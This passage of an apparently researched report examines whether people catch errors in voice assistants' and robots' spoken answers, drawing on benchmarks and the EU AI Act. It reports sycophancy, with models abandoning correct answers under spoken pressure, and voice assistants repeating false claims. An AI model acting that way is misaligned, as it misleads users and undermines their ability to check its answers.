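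An interface could also mark uncertainty in both text and voice. *Mixing Modes* (2024) describes a design that shows hedging words in grey while a synthetic voice says them more slowly and at a lower pitch. A person who glances at the screen would see which parts were uncertain without interpreting the tone. As with tone alone, this could help people find errors only if hedges were more common in wrong answers than in correct ones.

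Replay is the easiest remedy to build, but people seldom use it. Stokes and colleagues told listeners they could play each forecast as often as they liked, but listeners played it only once in 72% of trials in the first experiment and 79% in the second. Gover and Sharevski also let people listen again and change their ratings, with no apparent effect. A second hearing didn't help in Hong and Findlater's dictation experiment either.

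People press a replay button only if they already suspect something is wrong or know they missed something, so it can't help a listener who heard 23:40 clearly and believed it. It is unknown whether a pause button would work better. Pausing could give people time to think about a difficult sentence, but only if they noticed the difficulty while the voice was still speaking.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

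Among the spoken remedies, calibrated confidence and a single sentence of evidence have the best support for raising sensitivity. Written sources also raise it, mainly when people open them. Expressing doubt constantly, or attaching warnings to true and false claims alike, can only change how suspicious people are overall. A robot's hesitation could raise sensitivity if the robot hesitates more when it is wrong, but otherwise it could only change overall suspicion.

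The difference matters most when errors are rare. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 spoken answers, 100 of them wrong, and people behave as they did in the experiment by González and colleagues. Listeners who hear only the system's confidence would catch 60 errors and reject about 214 correct answers. Those who also hear one sentence of evidence would catch 66 errors and reject about 133 correct answers. Listeners without the evidence could also catch 66 errors by becoming more suspicious, but they would reject about 260 correct answers instead of 133.

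## What does this mean for overseeing voice assistants and robots?

When a station assistant gives the wrong time for the last train, three people might catch the error. The traveller hears the answer once. A reviewer at the railway company may read it in a log the next morning. If a robot gave the answer, a member of staff may be standing beside it. Each of these people has different things to check the answer against.

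| | Record of the answer | Time to check | Sources | Chance to compare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User of a smart speaker | Usually only memory | Little | Rarely offered | Only by asking again |
| Reviewer working from logs | A transcript, sometimes a recording | Plenty, but after the event | Only those the log kept | Many answers to the same question |
| Operator beside a robot | Usually only memory | Until the robot acts | Rarely offered | What the robot is visibly doing |

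### Which evidence applies to whom

The listening experiments apply most directly to the everyday user. Like the people who heard the Moses questions, the traveller hears the words once, at the assistant's pace. If the assistant is on a phone that also shows a transcript, the traveller can look back, and the reading experiments are a better guide.

A reviewer reads instead of listening, so it should matter little that speech is fleeting or that the voice is pleasant. The evidence that readers also miss many errors, especially when a reassuring explanation comes with the answer, still applies. But a reviewer can notice that the assistant told one traveller 23:40 and another 22:40, a discrepancy neither traveller could know about. Analysts of air traffic recordings likewise found errors that controllers had missed, though too late to help those flights.

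A transcript can also hide an error because it leaves out the caller's tone. Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* quotes a June 2026 study by Martijn Bartelds, Federico Bianchi and James Zou, who tested four commercial voice systems on calls where tone mattered. All four acted on the words alone, approving bank transfers that callers authorised in frightened voices and enrolling callers whose agreement was plainly sarcastic. A reviewer who saw only "yes, great, sign me up" in the transcript would have no reason to object.

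Logs of spoken conversations may be incomplete in other ways. *InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the audio stream from GPT-Live, OpenAI's current voice system, has no timestamps and leaves out silences, so the researchers had to reconstruct when the system had spoken. Users also interrupt, so a log that keeps the whole generated answer may include a correction that the user talked over and never heard.

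The closest evidence on robot operators comes from the drone mission, in which students often gave in when the robot wrongly objected. The students couldn't check the objections, though, and a trained operator may do better. Operators can't spot a false statement by looking, as they can a dropped cup, and they have to decide before the robot moves.

### How many errors get through

The number of errors that reach people depends on how many the system makes as well as on how many people catch:

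uncaught errors = answers × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

In an invented example, an assistant gives 1,000 answers.

| Error rate | Share caught | Errors made | Errors uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 50 | 25 |
| 5% | 40% | 50 | 30 |
| 8% | 50% | 80 | 40 |
| 8% | 40% | 80 | 48 |

Cutting detection from 50% to 40% adds five uncaught errors, as many as raising the error rate from 5% to 6% would. A small difference in accuracy between a voice assistant and a typed one can therefore matter as much as a fairly large difference in how well people catch errors.

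The hypothetical drop in detection is about the size of the drop in the Moses experiment, where listeners missed 21% more distorted questions than readers did. If the same drop applied to AI answers, a voice system would have to make about a fifth fewer errors than a text system for its users to miss no more errors.

### Do voice systems make more mistakes?

In early 2026, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news, tested three voice assistants on 20 false claims about health, politics and world news (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026, in *Risky AI*). For each claim, NewsGuard asked the assistants neutrally whether it was true, asked a leading question that assumed it was, and requested a radio-style script presenting it as fact.

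| False claims repeated | Neutral question | Leading question | Request for a script | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Voice | 1 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 13 of 60 (22%) |
| Gemini Live | 1 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 14 of 60 (23%) |
| Alexa+ | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 60 |

The leading-question figures for ChatGPT and Gemini are the totals minus the figures for the other prompts. NewsGuard's article is inconsistent about the order of the two script figures. The table follows the order in the article's detailed results, which matches the chart described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods*.

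Someone who requests a fake news script knows it is false, so the script column is weak evidence about errors that users miss. The neutral questions are closer to ordinary use, but one failure in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 25%, so we can't get a dependable error rate from this test for the calculation above.

Alexa+ shows that a voice assistant can avoid repeating false claims. Amazon told NewsGuard that it draws on partnerships with news organisations and has guardrails throughout the product. But the scoring counted a refusal to answer as a success, so a perfect score doesn't mean that Alexa+ always answered correctly.

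The test also does not show whether speech made ChatGPT or Gemini worse, because NewsGuard did not also test the same prompts as text. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time that January. That rate is higher than the voice figures, but it covers different claims and products. Results also vary with the questions and the date. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 questions built on Chinese, Iranian and Russian false narratives.

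Better evidence comes from giving one model the same task in writing and aloud. Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Text to Voice* with tool calling, in which a model operates other software, for example by sending a booking system a destination and a time. They turned written requests into synthetic speech and kept the correct answers the same. On a benchmark of 313 such requests, models scored 1.8 to 4.8 points lower with speech than with text. The best model scored 70.4 with speech. If the scores are percentages correct, a gap in that range would mean roughly 6% to 19% more errors for that model.

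In most of the added failures, the model picked the right tool but misheard a detail and filled in the wrong value. For example, an assistant might open the booking system but enter 23:40 instead of 22:40. These errors are among the easier ones to catch if the assistant repeats the request before acting.

The gap between models' performance with speech and with text depends on the model and the task. *S³-Bench* (2026), which tests scientific vocabulary, found that nearly all speech-enabled models did worse than the text models they were built on, most by more than 5% and two by more than 10%. In *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash found answers in a passage almost equally well from audio (0.588) and from a transcript (0.589), but Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, an older, smaller model, did worse from audio (0.477) than from a transcript (0.561).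 In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026), all four models did worse with speech, but for the model examined most closely, one kind of logic puzzle accounted for most of the difference on one benchmark.

All these comparisons change how the question is delivered, but they don't isolate the effect of having to answer aloud. That effect may matter more, because a person waiting on the line won't tolerate a long silence. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025) compares text generation to drafting, since a model can revise before it answers, and speech generation to a live performance. It also acknowledges that comparing commercial products can't separate the effect of modality from that of their other differences.

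That caveat applies to the largest gap. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 278 simulated customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. GPT-5, working in text with time to reason, completed 85%. Three voice agents completed 31% to 51% with clear audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions.

The gap has since narrowed. In its update *τ-voice*, Sierra, which developed the test, reports that the best voice agent scored 67% in April 2026, up from 30% the previous August. The best text models remained at about 85%, while GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before answering, scored 54%. Since the best voice agent beat that model, speech alone can't explain the original gap, and time to think probably explains much of it. A failed task also differs from a false statement. Callers know at once when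 a login fails, but they may not notice that the agent changed an order incorrectly.

Voice products increasingly pass hard questions to stronger models. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) says that its voice models can delegate complex work, and that on their own they are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, a text model. So a listener may get answers of quite different quality in the same voice. The card's safety tests cover disallowed content and don't compare factual accuracy between speech and text.

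Long conversations are also a problem. He et al. asked voice systems questions whose answers depended on earlier parts of the conversation, including some with no answer. In one, a user who had dictated a shopping list asked which store to go to, though neither side had mentioned a store. The commercial systems handled between 67% and 88% of such questions correctly. A reader could scroll up to check whether a store had been mentioned, but a listener twenty turns in would have to remember.

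### Asking a voice assistant to think again

A user who doubts a spoken answer will often just say so, but that is a weak check if the assistant gives in too easily, a failing known as sycophancy. *Hearing is Believing? Evaluating and Analyzing Audio Language Model Sycophancy with SYAUDIO* (Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models abandoned correct answers under pressure, which ranged from "Are you sure?" to a user insisting on a particular wrong answer. The researchers asked arithmetic and moral questions in text or speech, and applied the pressure in either form too.

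| Correct answers abandoned | All text | Only the pressure spoken | Only the question spoken | All spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.6% | 5.6% | 4.1% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4o mini models | 3.8% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 23.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 34.8% | 42.4% | 45.1% | 80.2% |
| Average | 14.1% | 18.4% | 18.5% | 41.5% |

Speech made a large difference when both sides used it, which is the condition most like talking to an assistant, and a modest difference when only one side did.

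Some of this may be confusion rather than deference. The measure counts any change away from a correct answer, and the questions had four options. A model that lost the question and picked an option at random would abandon 75% of its correct answers and fix 25% of its wrong ones. Qwen2-Audio abandoned 80% and fixed 26%, close to the rates expected from guessing. The two commercial models changed far fewer answers, so their results look less like guessing. Yao and colleagues suggest that models retain spoken questions less reliably and respond more strongly to spoken pressure.

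The user can't take a changed answer as a sign that the first one was wrong. Pressing the assistant didn't reliably fix real mistakes either. On average, the models corrected 31% of their initially wrong answers when everything was text and 23% when everything was spoken. The models are older than those now in use, and the test covers speech going into the model, so it doesn't measure whether people notice when the answer changes.

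### What people question in real conversations

Laboratory participants know that researchers are watching them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examines what people do on their own, using 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real text conversations with chatbots from 2023 to 2025. In about 369,000 of these exchanges, the chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied to it. An AI classifier sorted the replies into those that accepted the answer, those that checked it ("What is your source?") and those that challenged it ("The notice says Monday").

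Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers. Biswas and Lin didn't establish which answers were wrong, so this figure doesn't show how often users caught errors. If 5% had been wrong and users had questioned every one of them, about 83% of the questioned answers would still have been correct. Users who went on without comment may have looked the answer up elsewhere. The people in the larger collection shared their conversations publicly, so they may not be typical users.

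Questioning was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five relevant exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common when people wanted technical help (14%) or information (12%) than help with writing (5%). Users could therefore question answers from a voice assistant used mostly for quick facts more often than those from a typed writing assistant, even if speech did not make them more careful.

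Phrases that appeal to research, experts or reports turned up in 31.9% of the chatbots' answers, or about 21% after correcting for the detector's mistakes, but only 1.33% of the answers contained a web address. The records may have lost some links, but if that figure is roughly right, many people who read AI answers have little more to inspect than people who hear them. In that case, experiments that give readers a good source may overstate what users lose by switching to voice.

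Expressions of uncertainty were associated with only small differences in what users did. When uncertainty was expressed, the odds of checking rather than accepting were 10% higher, and the odds of challenging rather than accepting were 4% higher. The uncertainty may not have caused these differences, because people may ask hedged questions about harder topics.

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent for voice, and transcripts alone wouldn't be enough. "Really?" can be a challenge or mild surprise depending on the tone, and "mm-hm" may mean only that the person is still listening. Researchers would need accurately timed recordings of both sides, notes on where the user cut an answer short, and a record of what was on the screen, since a user with a transcript can read as well as listen. To measure error detection, they would have to establish independently which answers were wrong.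 To learn whether speech mattered, they would need typed conversations about the same kinds of tasks. Recordings of people in their homes are also much harder to share than anonymised text.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to bring the system to a safe halt with a button or similar procedure. Finally, they must be able to remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

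These duties don't apply yet. Amendments agreed in 2026 moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for AI systems with listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and credit. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they moved it from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Even then, Article 14 won't cover most voice assistants. One that interviews job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that gives out train times generally would not. Article 50 applies more widely to conversational systems and requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI unless it is obvious. That may help someone who mistakes a synthetic caller for a person, but it doesn't help a traveller notice a wrong train time.

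Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't distinguish between text, speech, avatars and robots. It calls for "appropriate human-machine interface tools" and for measures that suit the risk and the context. A regulator could argue that a system which reads complex recommendations aloud, with no transcript or replay, doesn't let an overseer interpret them correctly. But the article doesn't require a transcript. The Act separately requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it doesn't generally require them to keep the audio.

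The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is also weaker than it looks, because awareness might make them more suspicious but gives them no new evidence about which answers are wrong. It may not even change their behaviour, since students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues often followed a chatbot they had rated as unreliable. The duty to make anomalies detectable is more useful for spoken systems, because it requires giving the overseer something to check the output against.

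### What speech and robots make easier

Text isn't always available as the safer alternative to speech, because blind users usually hear written answers through a screen reader. But a screen reader lets them go back, move word by word and have a word spelled out, which would expose a dictation error such as "OU" for "owe you". Some blind users read with a braille display. A talking assistant keeps these options open only if it also provides its answer as text.

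Speech interfaces work better for some people than for others. In the τ-Voice tests, xAI's voice agent performed 38% worse with unfamiliar accents than with clear American speech, while Google's agent was almost unaffected. People whose accents a system handles badly would face more errors, however carefully they listened. Deaf users need the text because they can't rely on hearing the speech.

Someone who is driving, cooking or carrying a patient can't safely read a screen, so without a spoken answer they may get no answer at all. Even if listeners miss more errors than readers do, an accurate assistant could leave them better informed than no answer would. As in the cockpit, spoken answers should be short enough that nobody has to write them down.

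An operator in the room with a robot can see its arm reach for the wrong box and stop it before it gets there, which a log doesn't allow. Speech can make stopping it quicker, because someone with both hands full can shout "stop" without finding a button.

How much quicker depends on the system. The fastest agent in the τ-Voice tests took 0.9 seconds to respond, during which a robot moving at one metre per second would travel 90 centimetres. He and colleagues measured a delay of about 1.5 seconds between GPT-Live's server and their own computer. Both figures come from conversation, and a detector built into the robot to recognise only the word "stop" could be faster. The fastest τ-Voice agent was also the worst at ignoring sounds that weren't meant for it, such as a cough or a remark to someone else. In a robot, that fault would cause needless halts. These are less harmful than missed halts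 until operators get tired of them and switch the feature off. A physical stop button still works when the room is too noisy for the microphone.
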